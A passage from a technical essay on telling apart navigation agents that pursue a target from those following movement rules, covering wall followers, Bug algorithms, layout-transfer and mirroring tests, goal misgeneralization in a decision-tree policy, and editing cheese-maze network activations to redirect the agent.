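The grid below has two blocks of wall, marked #, and a target at T. A, B and C are starting squares. Square W is open at first, and the experimenter fills it with a wall for the detour test.

```
row 5   .  C  W  .  .  T  .
row 4   .  #  #  .  #  #  .
row 3   .  #  #  .  #  #  .
row 2   .  #  #  .  #  #  .
row 1   A  .  .  .  .  .  B
        1  2  3  4  5  6  7
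```

An agent that follows the left-hand rule starts facing up at A and B, and right at C. Each episode ends when the agent touches T.

| Start | Wall at W | Wall follower's moves | Shortest open route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 9 | 9 |
| B | No | 15 | 5 |
| C | No | 4 | 4 |
| C | Yes | 14 | 14 |

The agent reaches T every time. In the detour test, it turns back from the new wall, takes five steps away from T, then goes around the left-hand block and takes the shortest open route to T. It does this in one continuous movement, as Köhler expected of a real solution, although the rule does not refer to T.

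Only the run from B looks wrong. The target is five moves away, but the agent goes left along the bottom row and around most of the grid. The success rate alone would not show this, and neither would runs from only A and C.

The failure is obvious when the target is at (4,3), in the middle corridor. An agent that takes a shortest route from A gets there in five moves. The wall follower keeps to the outer wall and passes both ends of the corridor without entering it.

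The paired mazes from the previous section also identify a wall follower, but only if the experimenter records which way it turns at the fork. Neither maze has a loop once the block is in place, so a wall follower reaches the target in both, even though it first turns into the blocked branch in one of them.

### Bug algorithms

Robotics has similar rules that do contain a target. Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, asked how little information a robot needs to guarantee that it reaches a given point. Their robot is given its own coordinates and the target's, and it detects obstacles only by touch. It can store a few numbers but no map.

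Their first procedure, Bug1, has three steps:

1. Move straight toward the target until you reach it or hit an obstacle.
2. Follow the obstacle's edge all the way around, and remember the point on it that is closest to the target.
3. Return to that point by the shorter way along the edge, then go back to step 1.

If the straight line from the closest point runs into the same obstacle, the target is unreachable and the robot stops. If the target is reachable, Bug1 guarantees that the robot gets there. The robot leaves each obstacle at the point nearest the target, so it hits the next one at a point closer to the target than where it left the last. It therefore never returns to an obstacle it has left. Its straight runs stay within the starting distance of the target, and Lumelsky and Stepanov assume that only finitely many obstacles lie within that distance, so the robot eventually has no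 new obstacles to hit and reaches the target.

If D is the straight-line distance at the start and pᵢ is the perimeter of the i-th obstacle within D of the target, the length P of the whole path satisfies

P ≤ D + 1.5 Σ pᵢ.

The factor of 1.5 comes from one full circuit of an obstacle plus at most half a circuit to get back to the point closest to the goal. LaValle (2020) points out that the robot can tell when it has completed the circuit without leaving a marker, because its readings of the goal's position begin to repeat.

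Under Bug2, a less cautious rule, the robot follows the straight line from start to target, and when it hits an obstacle it always turns the same way, say left. It follows the edge until it meets the line again at a point closer to the target than where it hit, with the way ahead clear. Bug2 also guarantees that the robot gets to any reachable target, but in a maze-like obstacle it may go over the same stretch of edge several times. If the line crosses obstacle i a total of nᵢ times, the robot passes any point on its edge at most nᵢ/2 times.

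The U-shaped barrier from the previous section shows how well such a rule can do. In a grid version of Bug2, an agent that starts inside the U at (6,5) turns left at the wall and follows it out of the U and over the top. It meets row 5 again at (8,5) and steps onto the target at (9,5). This takes 17 steps, the same as the shortest open route. Under Bug1, the agent takes 49 steps: 32 for a full circuit, 16 to get back to (8,5) and one to reach the target.

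The Pledge rule gets an agent out of the same barrier without any target. The agent follows the wall while counting its turns, and leaves only when it faces its preferred direction again and its left and right turns cancel out. Lumelsky and Stepanov note that the rule solves the problem of escaping a maze, not of finding a point.

If the preferred direction is right, the agent follows the wall from (6,5) to (3,9), where its turns cancel, and then moves along the top row to the corner at (9,9). From there it follows the outer wall around the grid and touches the target at (9,5) on its 41st move. If the episode ends there, it looks like a successful detour in the record. If the target were one column further in, at (8,5), the agent would never touch it.

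### Gradients, vehicles and steering

A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds food by climbing a chemical gradient. It swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. While the concentration of a food chemical is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs toward the food last longer. It stores a trace of recent concentrations but does not store any location.

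A gradient climber can recover from displacement anywhere the gradient reaches. Whether it passes a detour test depends on what it climbs. A chemical spreads around a barrier, so its concentration rises along the open route and the climber follows that route to the source. Light shines straight through a transparent wall, so an agent that climbs toward brightness gets stuck against the wall.

The same distinction applies inside a policy. An agent that always moves to a position with a lower step count, using the counts from the earlier detour check, takes a perfect detour. Its rule is trivial, since the search that produced the counts had already found the route. An experimenter who discovers that a policy moves to raise or lower some quantity still has to find out whether the environment supplies that quantity or the network computes it.

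In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines, with two light sensors in front wired directly to two wheels behind. Suppose each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left then speeds up the right wheel more, so the vehicle turns toward the lamp and hits it at speed. If each sensor instead slows the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns toward the lamp, slows down and stops facing it. Braitenberg jokingly called the first behavior aggression and the second love.

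These vehicles reach the lamp from many starting points, although they easily get stuck in corners. The web page *Braitenberg Vehicles* describes Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", which is that inferring a mechanism from behavior is much harder than building one that produces the behavior.

Fajen, Warren and colleagues (2003), in *A Dynamical Model of Visually-Guided Steering, Obstacle Avoidance, and Route Selection*, fitted a steering rule to people. Volunteers walked around a 12-meter-square room wearing headsets that displayed a goal and sometimes an obstacle. They turned faster toward goals that were nearer or further to the side, and turned away more sharply from obstacles that were nearer or closer to straight ahead. The model turns these findings into an equation for the walker's heading φ:

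φ̈ = −b φ̇ − k_g (φ − ψ_g)(e^(−c₁d_g) + c₂) + Σ k_o (φ − ψ_o) e^(−c₃|φ − ψ_o|) e^(−c₄d_o).

Here ψ_g and d_g are the direction and distance of the goal, ψ_o and d_o are those of an obstacle, and the sum runs over all obstacles. The first term damps turning, the second pulls the heading toward the goal, and the third pushes it away from obstacles. With the fitted values c₁ = c₂ = 0.4, a goal 2 meters away pulls almost twice as hard as a goal 8 meters away in the same direction.

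The model also produces route choices. In simulations, the goal was 15 degrees to one side and an obstacle was 4 meters ahead, between the walker's heading and the goal. The simulated walker went around the outside when the obstacle and the goal were at most 7 degrees apart, and around the inside when they were at least 10 degrees apart. Between those angles, the route depended on the distance to the goal. The model never compares the two routes, and only obstacles within about 30 degrees of the heading and 4 meters ahead have much effect. Fajen and colleagues limit the model to simple scenes in which the walker can sense the goal, and they expect mazes to require more global knowledge.

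### What the rules contain

The rules differ in what an experimenter would have to change to send the agent somewhere else.

| Rule | What it uses | To send the agent elsewhere | After the agent touches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall follower | Its heading and the nearest wall | Rebuild the walls | Moves on |
| Pledge rule | A preferred direction and a count of turns | Change the direction, without choosing an end point | Moves on |
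| Bug1 and Bug2 | The positions of the target and the robot, and touch | Change the stored target | Stops |
| Gradient climber | Present and recent readings | Move the source | Hovers nearby |
| Vehicle with same-side, slowing wires | Two sensor readings | Move the lamp | Rests facing it |
| Steering model | Directions and distances of the goal and nearby obstacles | Move the goal | Overshoots, since its speed is constant, and turns back |

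A Bug algorithm has a pursued location, its stored target, although it doesn't plan a whole route in advance. The gradient climber, the vehicle and the steering model rely on sensing something at the target, so they should be classed with approach to a visible cue unless they can also get past a barrier. A wall follower has neither a stored target nor a sensed one, even though it outperforms most of the others in a loop-free maze.

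### Letting the episode run on

A wall follower and a policy that pursues a location differ most clearly in what they do after reaching the target. Episodes that end on arrival, as in CoinRun, can't show this difference because the last recorded position is the target in both cases.

The remedy is to leave the target in place, let the episode continue after the agent reaches it, and watch what the agent does next. On the small grid without the wall at W, the wall follower circles the outer wall and returns to T every 20 steps. In 200 further steps, it is on T 10 times and within one square of it 15 percent of the time. A policy that pursues T but has no action for standing still might step back and forth between T and a neighboring square, staying within one square of T the whole time.

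The experimenter can then move the agent off the target to (7,3), three squares past T, facing down. From there, the wall follower keeps going and takes 17 moves to get back to T, while a policy that pursues T turns around and gets back in three.

Staying at the target is not conclusive on its own, because a corner can trap an agent that keeps pushing into it. A control run should put the agent on the same square with the target somewhere else, to see whether it still stays. Braitenberg's slowing vehicle would pass even with this control, so staying doesn't show that an agent can plan.

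Leaving the target is even weaker evidence. If every training episode ended on arrival, training never rewarded the policy for staying, so a policy that steered precisely to the target might do anything afterward. Stopping can also be a separate skill from steering. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that had to choose a "stop" action within 20 centimeters of a goal. The agents already received the goal's coordinates and their own, but did not learn to stop reliably until the researchers added an input that signaled when the goal was near.

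### The marble and the thermostat

Philosophers have long used simple physical systems to question whether behavior can show that something has a goal. A marble in a bowl passes the displacement test, and a thermostat brings a room back to the same temperature after someone opens a window. If these systems have no goals, the argument goes, then returning to an end state doesn't show that a trained policy has a goal.

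One reply is to require more than a return after displacement. A marble fails the detour test because a ridge between it and the lowest point stops it. Nagel's requirement that a system have internal parts that correct deviations also rules out the marble, but not the thermostat, which has a sensor, a heater and a setting. Turning the dial changes the temperature the room settles at, much as changing a Bug robot's stored coordinates changes where it goes.

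Daniel Dennett's reply is that we should describe a system by its goals when that helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A network that plays Go well without searching ahead only reacts to the board position, but the goal of winning is much easier to state than the network's mechanical description, which is a huge list of numbers.

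The Go example is also a reply to the objection, which can be made to any positive result, that the policy is "only following a fixed rule". Every frozen network without memory is a fixed rule from observations to actions. Whether it pursues a location depends on whether the position of some place helps determine its actions.

Dennett's standard depends on what an observer finds simple, while the other standard depends on what the system uses, so the two can give different results. They give the same result for the wall follower. Orseau and colleagues' scoring method favors a simple reactive rule for it, though they admit that one might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls".

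### Trained agents that follow walls

Wall following also emerges in trained networks. Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in virtual copies of real houses to reach a point specified relative to the start, such as 5 meters north and 2 meters west. The agents were blind and sensed only changes in their own position and heading. In 18 new houses, they reached the goal in about 95 percent of 1,008 episodes. They spent most of each episode near a wall.

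Wijmans and colleagues tested whether these agents were running something like a Bug algorithm, as their paths might suggest. They built a Bug robot for comparison and gave it an unfair advantage by telling it at each wall whether left or right was better. They measured efficiency by dividing the shortest path's length by the length of the path taken, and counted failures as zero. The Bug robot always arrived but scored 46 percent, against 63 percent for the blind agents. On the same measure, the wall follower's run from B on the small grid would score 33 percent.

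Agents restricted to the current observation almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or some 89 meters of travel, which is far more than a wall follower needs to remember.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it at the end of a run into a second blind agent and sent that agent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent scored 85 percent, rarely followed walls, cut out loops that the first agent had made, and crossed floor that the first agent had never touched. It did just as well traveling from the goal back to the start. Agents given an empty memory scored 13 points lower, as did agents given the memory of an untrained network that had been guided along the same path.

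This is strong evidence that an agent that follows walls can have a usable map in its memory, so wall following on a first visit to a house is no reason to conclude that an agent has stored nothing about where things are. A blind agent has to bump into things to find a doorway in an unfamiliar house, whatever goal it is pursuing. The experiment is weaker evidence that the first agent used the map to choose its route, because Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to use such memories.

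The result also depends on the training. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest paths instead of following walls, but it always failed in new houses. For agents with depth cameras, the evidence of a map was inconclusive. A decoder reconstructed the floor plan better from a trained agent's memory than from an untrained agent's on one measure, but worse on another.

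Other trained agents combine a fixed search with a direct approach to the target. In *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks* (2024), the best agent in one star-shaped maze walked in circles around the center room until it saw the target, then went straight to it. Such an agent would pass a displacement test from any start where its circling brings the target into view. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sorted the paths of agents in a simulated pool into five types, including circling, testing the corners and direct navigation. A single agent could use different types in different episodes, so one path is not enough to classify it.

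Agents can also converge on a place without using a map. *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up* (2024) describes simulated agents that evolved to find a patch using only the visual angles of the walls around them. Some traveled in straight segments, turning when the view reached a certain threshold, while others wandered with a bias toward the patch. Noise in the visual angles disrupted the first kind but not the second. Adding noise to the input can therefore distinguish mechanisms that lead to the same place.

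*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) trained agents with memory on random 10 by 10 mazes and let them keep it each time they reached the goal. Their routes soon became shorter, but according to the paper, reaching goals quickly doesn't show whether an agent encodes spatial relationships or relies on memorized patterns.

### What a further test must add

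To test for planning, the experimenter has to make the agent choose a route before it touches the obstacle. The agent can start at (1,5), well outside the opening of the U-shaped barrier. From there, Bug2 walks into the U, hits the far wall and comes out again, taking 22 steps, while a policy that uses the walls it can see on the screen goes around the outside in 16. Starting inside the U can't separate Bug2 from a policy that takes the shortest route, because both need 17 steps. A blind agent can't pass the outside-start test on a first visit, so the experimenter should let it explore the layout and keep its memory for a second run.

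To test for a target, the experimenter has to vary its position independently of the walls. The target should be away from the outer wall in some runs and beside a separate block in others, and the episode should continue after arrival. Then the experimenter should move the target while leaving every wall and the starting position unchanged. A wall follower will take the same path, while a Bug robot given the new coordinates will go to the new place. If the walls change at the same time, a different path could be a response to either change.

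## Changing the layout

A policy that follows a movement habit can still reach its usual endpoint after being displaced or blocked by a new barrier, because the rest of the level still suits the habit. In a transfer test, the experimenter rebuilds the level so that this endpoint lies in a different direction, then checks whether the policy still reaches it. A single run can be enough to distinguish a habit of moving right from the pursuit of a particular place. But the new level may look unlike anything the network was trained on, which makes a failure harder to interpret than in the earlier tests.

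### Five changes to one level

Suppose a policy trained in an open 9 by 9 grid. It started at (1,3), and a painted door at (9,6) marked the end of the level. Reaching the door earned the reward and ended the episode. Three candidates fit this training:

- The rightward rule is "right if free, otherwise up".
- The coordinate-seeker takes a shortest open route to (9,6).
- The place-seeker takes a shortest open route to the door, wherever the door is.

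All three candidates reach the door in 11 moves. In the tests, touching the door no longer ends the episode, and the agent has 40 steps. The table shows where each one ends up.

| Change | Start | Door | Rightward rule | Coordinate-seeker | Place-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror left to right | (9,3) | (1,6) | (9,9) | (9,6) | (1,6) |
| Quarter turn clockwise | (3,9) | (6,1) | (9,9) | (9,6) | (6,1) |
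| Swap start and door | (9,6) | (1,3) | (9,9) | (9,6), without moving | (1,3) |
| Enlarge to 13 by 13 | (1,3) | (13,6) | (13,13), passing the door | (9,6) | (13,6) |
| Door on the left, start in the middle | (5,3) | (1,6) | (9,9) | (9,6) | (1,6) |

Mirroring keeps every distance and obstacle but reverses left and right. In this grid, the rightward rule can't move right from the new start, so it climbs through (9,6) to the top corner. The experimenter has to let the run finish, because after three steps the rightward rule and the coordinate-seeker are on the same square.

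A quarter turn changes the door's compass direction but keeps left turns as left turns. The distinction matters for rules that depend on the agent's heading, such as "go straight, and turn left whenever the way ahead is closed". An agent that follows this rule and starts facing right reaches the door in 11 moves in the training grid. If the experimenter rotates the grid and the agent's heading together, the agent still takes 11 moves. In the mirrored grid, it turns the wrong way at the first wall and doesn't touch the door until its 37th move. A policy that passes rotations but fails mirrorings is therefore probably following a turning rule. In a side-view game such as CoinRun, only mirroring is practical, because a quarter turn would make the floor a side wall.

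Swapping the start and the door leaves the walls where they were, so the picture barely changes. However, a policy that pursues (9,6) then starts on its target, where it looks the same as a policy that has frozen. Starting the agent a few squares to one side solves this.

Enlarging the grid is the clearest test of whether a policy heads for fixed coordinates. It separates the rightward rule from the place-seeker only if the episode continues after the policy reaches the door, since both reach it. A larger grid also makes the task harder. In the language-model experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the share of correct moves fell from 97 percent on 7 by 7 grids to 79 percent on 15 by 15 grids.

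The last change is the best controlled because the experimenter can run the policy twice from the same start, once with the door on the right and once with it on the left, and keep everything else the same. Any difference between the runs must then come from the door's position or from chance.

### Comparing levels in pairs

Arghal and colleagues offer a template for such comparisons. They made 300 grids of five sizes, from empty ones to mazes without loops, and gave their agent 10 attempts at each. They then mirrored each grid, rotated it by a quarter turn, swapped the start and the goal, or transposed it (turning rows into columns). Each change preserves the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length, so a longer route or denser walls can't explain a drop in performance.

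Researchers should work out what each candidate explanation predicts before changing the layout, because some changes can't distinguish the candidates. For example, transposition reflects the grid across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. If the grid is empty and the start and target are in those two corners, the layout stays the same, so every candidate predicts the same behavior as before.

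They counted a move as correct if it lay on any shortest route. This is better than comparing exact paths, because a policy that seeks a place but prefers sideways moves would take a different but equally short path in a rotated grid.

Each grid was compared with its changed version using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The experimenter calculates one score per grid, such as the success rate over 10 runs, and subtracts the changed grid's score from the original's. The experimenter then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the change has no effect, the two sums should be similar.

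For example, suppose a policy does better in the original version than in the mirrored version for seven of eight levels, and the exception is the level with the smallest difference. The positive ranks add up to 35 and the negative ones to 1. There are 256 ways to assign signs to eight ranks, and only four give a result at least this lopsided in either direction, so the p-value is 4/256, or about 0.016. Each level counts as one pair, so running the same level more times does not add pairs.

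Arghal and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the four changes. For the success rate and the share of correct moves, the smallest p-value was 0.18.

That result is weak evidence against a directional habit if the original grids have their targets on random sides. A preference for moving right then raises the score in about half of the originals and in the mirrored versions of the other half. The positive and negative differences cancel, so the test can miss even a strong preference. The experimenter should arrange every pair so that the "original" is the version with the target on the side used in training. If a policy always trained with the end of the level on the right, ordinary training levels already meet this condition.

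The same study tested how the agent responded to a useless object. In one set of grids, a key opened a door that blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its incorrect moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over a key, the agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal 71 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in matching grids without the key.

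An agent can therefore pass every mirroring and rotation test even if something besides the target also influences it. The equivalent test for a trained policy adds an object that often appeared near the reward in training. As with the coin detours, runs without the object show how often the agent crosses the object's square anyway.

The agent in this study was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. Its prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so nobody had to infer the intended goal from a training history. In the experiments with keys, the prompt also explained that keys open doors, which may have helped draw the agent toward the key. The method also works for small trained policies, but the finding that mirroring and rotation made no difference may not hold for them.

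### A decision tree that followed the wall

With a readable policy, an experimenter can check a transfer test against the policy's actual rule. SYMPOL, a method that trains decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, produced the wall-following tree described earlier, whose rules were to keep an empty square on the agent's left and not to step into lava. The tree solved DistShift, a gridworld with the goal always in the top-right corner. It used only a 3 by 3 block of squares that extended forward from the agent's row, with the agent in the middle of that row.

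*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* illustrates two failures after the researchers placed the goal and the lava at random. In one, the agent followed the wall until it reached lava and got stuck. In the other, it walked past the goal, which was on the square to its left, and then got stuck at the lava.

The paper presents this as a case of goal misgeneralization, as does Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which covers the same experiment. The label has some merit, because the agent kept enough skill to follow the wall and stay out of the lava but passed within one square of the goal without turning.

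But both runs ended with the agent stuck, which Langosco and colleagues count as a capability failure. Shah and colleagues require the policy to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and this tree had no rule for getting around lava that blocked its way. The agent also did not reach another target that could serve as a proxy goal, so capability failure is the better label for both runs. The walk past the goal supports only the narrower conclusion that the goal object did not attract this policy even at close range.

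A cleaner experiment would leave the lava in place and move only the goal. If the agent then followed the wall to the empty corner, it would act competently but miss the reward, which fits the broad definition of goal misgeneralization. It would still be following a movement rule, because no branch of the tree refers to the corner.

Rotating DistShift would not have exposed the problem. The tree tests squares relative to the agent, so if the level and the agent's heading rotate together, the observations and actions stay the same. The agent would pass every rotation without any information about where the goal is. Mirroring the level would put the wall on the agent's other side, so the rule would no longer match the level.

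The researchers also trained a new tree on levels with random goal and lava positions, and this one solved them. Marton prints its rules as a short program:

1. If the goal is on the square to the left or right, turn toward it.
2. If there is a wall two squares ahead, usually turn left, with exceptions when the goal is directly ahead or diagonally ahead to the right.
3. Otherwise, turn right if lava is directly ahead, and move forward if it isn't.

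The second tree responds to the goal only when the goal is on a square adjacent to the agent's. Until then, the agent searches by a fixed pattern of turns. An agent could therefore reach randomly placed goals by following a search rule and approaching a visible cue. Showing that it does more than this would still require a detour test.

### Simpler games and worst-case mazes

A policy that fails in a harder level may only lack the skill to complete it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, reduced this problem by making Atari games easier. They changed values in the game's memory while it ran. For example, they stopped all the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a road.

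Their example from Pong shows how such a change can reveal a shortcut. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and trained agents came to rely on the opponent's position as a guide to the ball's height. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced an agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be tracking the ball. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. The ball moves as before and the task is no harder, but agents that rely on the opponent do worse.

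To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 people each practice one of 15 games and then play both the original and an altered version. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Agents trained with IMPALA, one of the strongest methods in the comparison, saw their performance fall by more than half in 10 of them.

One of the two exceptions was a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. People's scores fell noticeably, though less than the agents' did. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe path that didn't exist in the new maze. People may therefore also need practice after a layout change, so an agent's first drop in score is not enough to show that it had memorized a route.

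For a navigation test, the experimenter can combine the two methods by mirroring a level and removing its enemies and gaps. If the agent still runs away from the door on a flat, empty floor, difficult obstacles can't be the reason. The simplified level may still be unfamiliar, though. For example, a road full of parked cars is easy to cross, but it is a new input for a network trained on moving traffic.

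Experimenters can also search for layouts in which a policy fails. In an early example, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had reached human-level performance on average over randomly generated mazes. By optimizing the structure of the maze, the researchers found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal. Other agents, including some with very different network designs, often failed in the same mazes.

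A maze that defeats the policy is a good reason to distrust an average over random layouts, but it doesn't identify the policy's goal. To tell a habit from a pursued place, the experimenter should search for layouts where the candidate rules predict different end points and the agent should be able to reach either. The experimenter must then rerun the selected layouts. If a policy fails 5 percent of the time in every maze, one run in each of 1,000 mazes will produce about 50 failures, even though those mazes are no harder than the rest.

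### When the picture is unfamiliar

Many game-playing policies use a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters that each respond to a particular pattern. The same filter works anywhere in the image, so the network can often recognize a wall that has moved. It has no built-in ability to recognize mirror images. A filter that responds to a slope rising to the right may not respond to one rising to the left, and if the training levels only had slopes rising to the right, nothing in training taught the network to recognize the other kind. The agent may then freeze or jump at the wrong moment in a mirrored level, whatever goal it was pursuing.

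Blüml and colleagues gave some of their agents a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. Color changes barely affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance, so an unfamiliar appearance is not the only cause of failure in altered games. Appearance may still matter for a network that does see pixels, and even a list of objects can contain positions that never occurred in training.

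Before testing the policy, the experimenter should test the code that mirrors the level. To do this, the experimenter can run the mirrored level, flip each image back before the network receives it, and swap "left" and "right" in the network's output. The network then effectively plays the original level, so its scores should match the original ones apart from chance. A larger drop means that the code contains an error.

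In the main control, the experimenter varies the scenery and the side of the door separately, starting the agent in the middle and testing all four combinations. The success rates below are for two invented policies.

| Scenery and door | Policy that moves right | Policy that pursues the door but fails in mirrored scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scenery, door on the right | 96% | 96% |
| Mirrored scenery, door on the right | 91% | 22% |
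| Usual scenery, door on the left | 4% | 88% |
| Mirrored scenery, door on the left | 3% | 19% |

The middle rows show that the first policy fails because of the door's position and the second because of the scenery. With only the first and last combinations, both policies would have seemed to fail because the door was on the left.

The agent's path matters as well as its success rate. If an agent in a mirrored level runs right and clears every obstacle, it can evidently interpret the scenery well enough to move through it. Its failure to reach a door on the left is then good evidence that it is not pursuing the door, provided that the door was in view and the agent can move left. A level where the route to a right-hand door begins with several steps to the left can test whether the agent can move left. Runs in which the agent freezes or dies among the mirrored obstacles are again capability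 failures.

If the policy fails among mirrored obstacles, the experimenter can train a new policy on both usual and mirrored levels. The mirrored training levels should have no door and should reward reaching a different target, such as a gem. The new policy then becomes familiar with the mirrored scenery and with moving left, but training never rewards it for going left to the door. The gem should appear equally often on each side. Otherwise, the policy could learn to go left whenever the scenery is mirrored.

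After this training, a practiced route to a door on the left can't explain a run toward that door. But the result applies only to the new policy. Training with gems in varied places, like training with the coin in random places, may itself encourage a network to head for visible objects, so the original policy could still have been following a rightward habit.

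## Moving the target from outside and from inside the network

A transfer test changes the whole level, so a policy can fail it for many reasons. A retargeting test changes only the target and keeps the start, the walls and the network's weights fixed. If the policy has a variable that represents the target, changing that variable should redirect the whole run, with different turns and a different endpoint. A movement rule has no such variable, so moving the target affects it only if the target is one of its cues.

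The experimenter can move the target from outside, by putting the object somewhere else in the level, or from inside, by leaving the level as it is and overwriting some of the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the picture to an action. Some targets are hard to move from outside. Moving the top-right corner of a maze requires rebuilding the maze, but editing the activations could in principle change where the network registers the corner.

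Retargeting moves the target, whereas outcome devaluation leaves it in place and changes what it is worth. Retargeting doesn't test for planning, since even a Bug robot, which doesn't plan, goes to whatever coordinates it is given.

### Location edits and direction edits

Almost any large edit changes what a network does, so a changed action doesn't show that the edit moved the target. Suppose a policy in an open 9 by 9 grid normally goes to an object at (9,9). One edit makes the network treat (3,7) as the object's position, and another adds a strong push to the left. Both edits make the agent move left if it starts at (5,7). If it starts at (1,7), the location edit makes it move right to (3,7), while the push holds it against the left wall. The experimenter should therefore keep the edit fixed and vary the starting square and the walls. If the edit changed the network's record of the object's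 position, the agent should reach the new position from every side.

A network can also contain a record of the target without using it. Researchers often look for such a record with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from a network's activations. Arghal and colleagues used probes to decode a language model's internal map of its grid, then checked whether its moves made sense on that map. This can explain a failed run, because the agent may be moving sensibly toward a target that its map puts in the wrong place. But only editing the record shows whether the agent's actions depend on it.

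### When the mouse goes to the cheese

Mini and colleagues tried both kinds of retargeting on a network that finds its way through the cheese maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese placed randomly in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. It was one of 15 networks, each with a training region of a different size.

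When the cheese is not in the corner, the mouse has to choose between them at the decision square, where the routes to each split. A maze has no decision square if the cheese lies on the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region.

They then tried to predict from three distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

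- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A logistic regression on these distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would go to the cheese in 82.4 percent of mazes it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 percent, so the regression removed a little over a third of the errors. The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of the three distances was greater.

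The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9 percent. In one maze that Mini and colleagues describe, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go two for cheese farther from the corner. The training may explain this, since the network earned reward for turning toward cheese only near the corner.

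There is only weak evidence that straight-line distance from the decision square matters separately from the number of steps. The two measures are strongly correlated (0.89), and dropping straight-line distance lowered accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. In a similar analysis of 13 of the networks, greater straight-line distance discouraged the mouse in nine, had no effect in three and slightly encouraged it in one.

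### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 in which the high values moved when the cheese moved.

To test whether the network used these channels to locate the cheese, they ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the 11 channels, and inserted them while it was processing the first maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same position should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other position.

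Across 200 mazes, substituting values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels encode the cheese's position, and the 11 percent suggests that they also encode a little about the rest of the maze.

The figure of 40 percent is harder to interpret on its own. It should not be close to 100, because the new position may lie down the same branch as the old one, and this network often ignores distant cheese. But it also includes any changes of action that took the mouse away from the new position. *ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robot-control policies, recommends scoring the direction of an edit's effect instead of treating any changed action as better goal following. In the maze, that would mean counting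 how often the new action was the first step toward the inserted position, and comparing that with the result of actually moving the cheese there.

In a second measurement, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and found a smaller effect.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
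| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese was in a different place. However, they also had more effect than the other channels when the cheese was in the same place, which the hypothesis does not predict. Mini and colleagues suspect they picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the actions. The average also includes many corridor squares where the mouse has no real choice, so it can hide large changes at a few forks.

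### Redirecting the mouse with one number

In the next experiment, Mini and colleagues edited the record by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation as usual. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position. In other mazes it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

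To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square of a maze in turn, and calculated how probable the direct route to that square was. For a route of t steps, with action aᵢ taken in state sᵢ, the score is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

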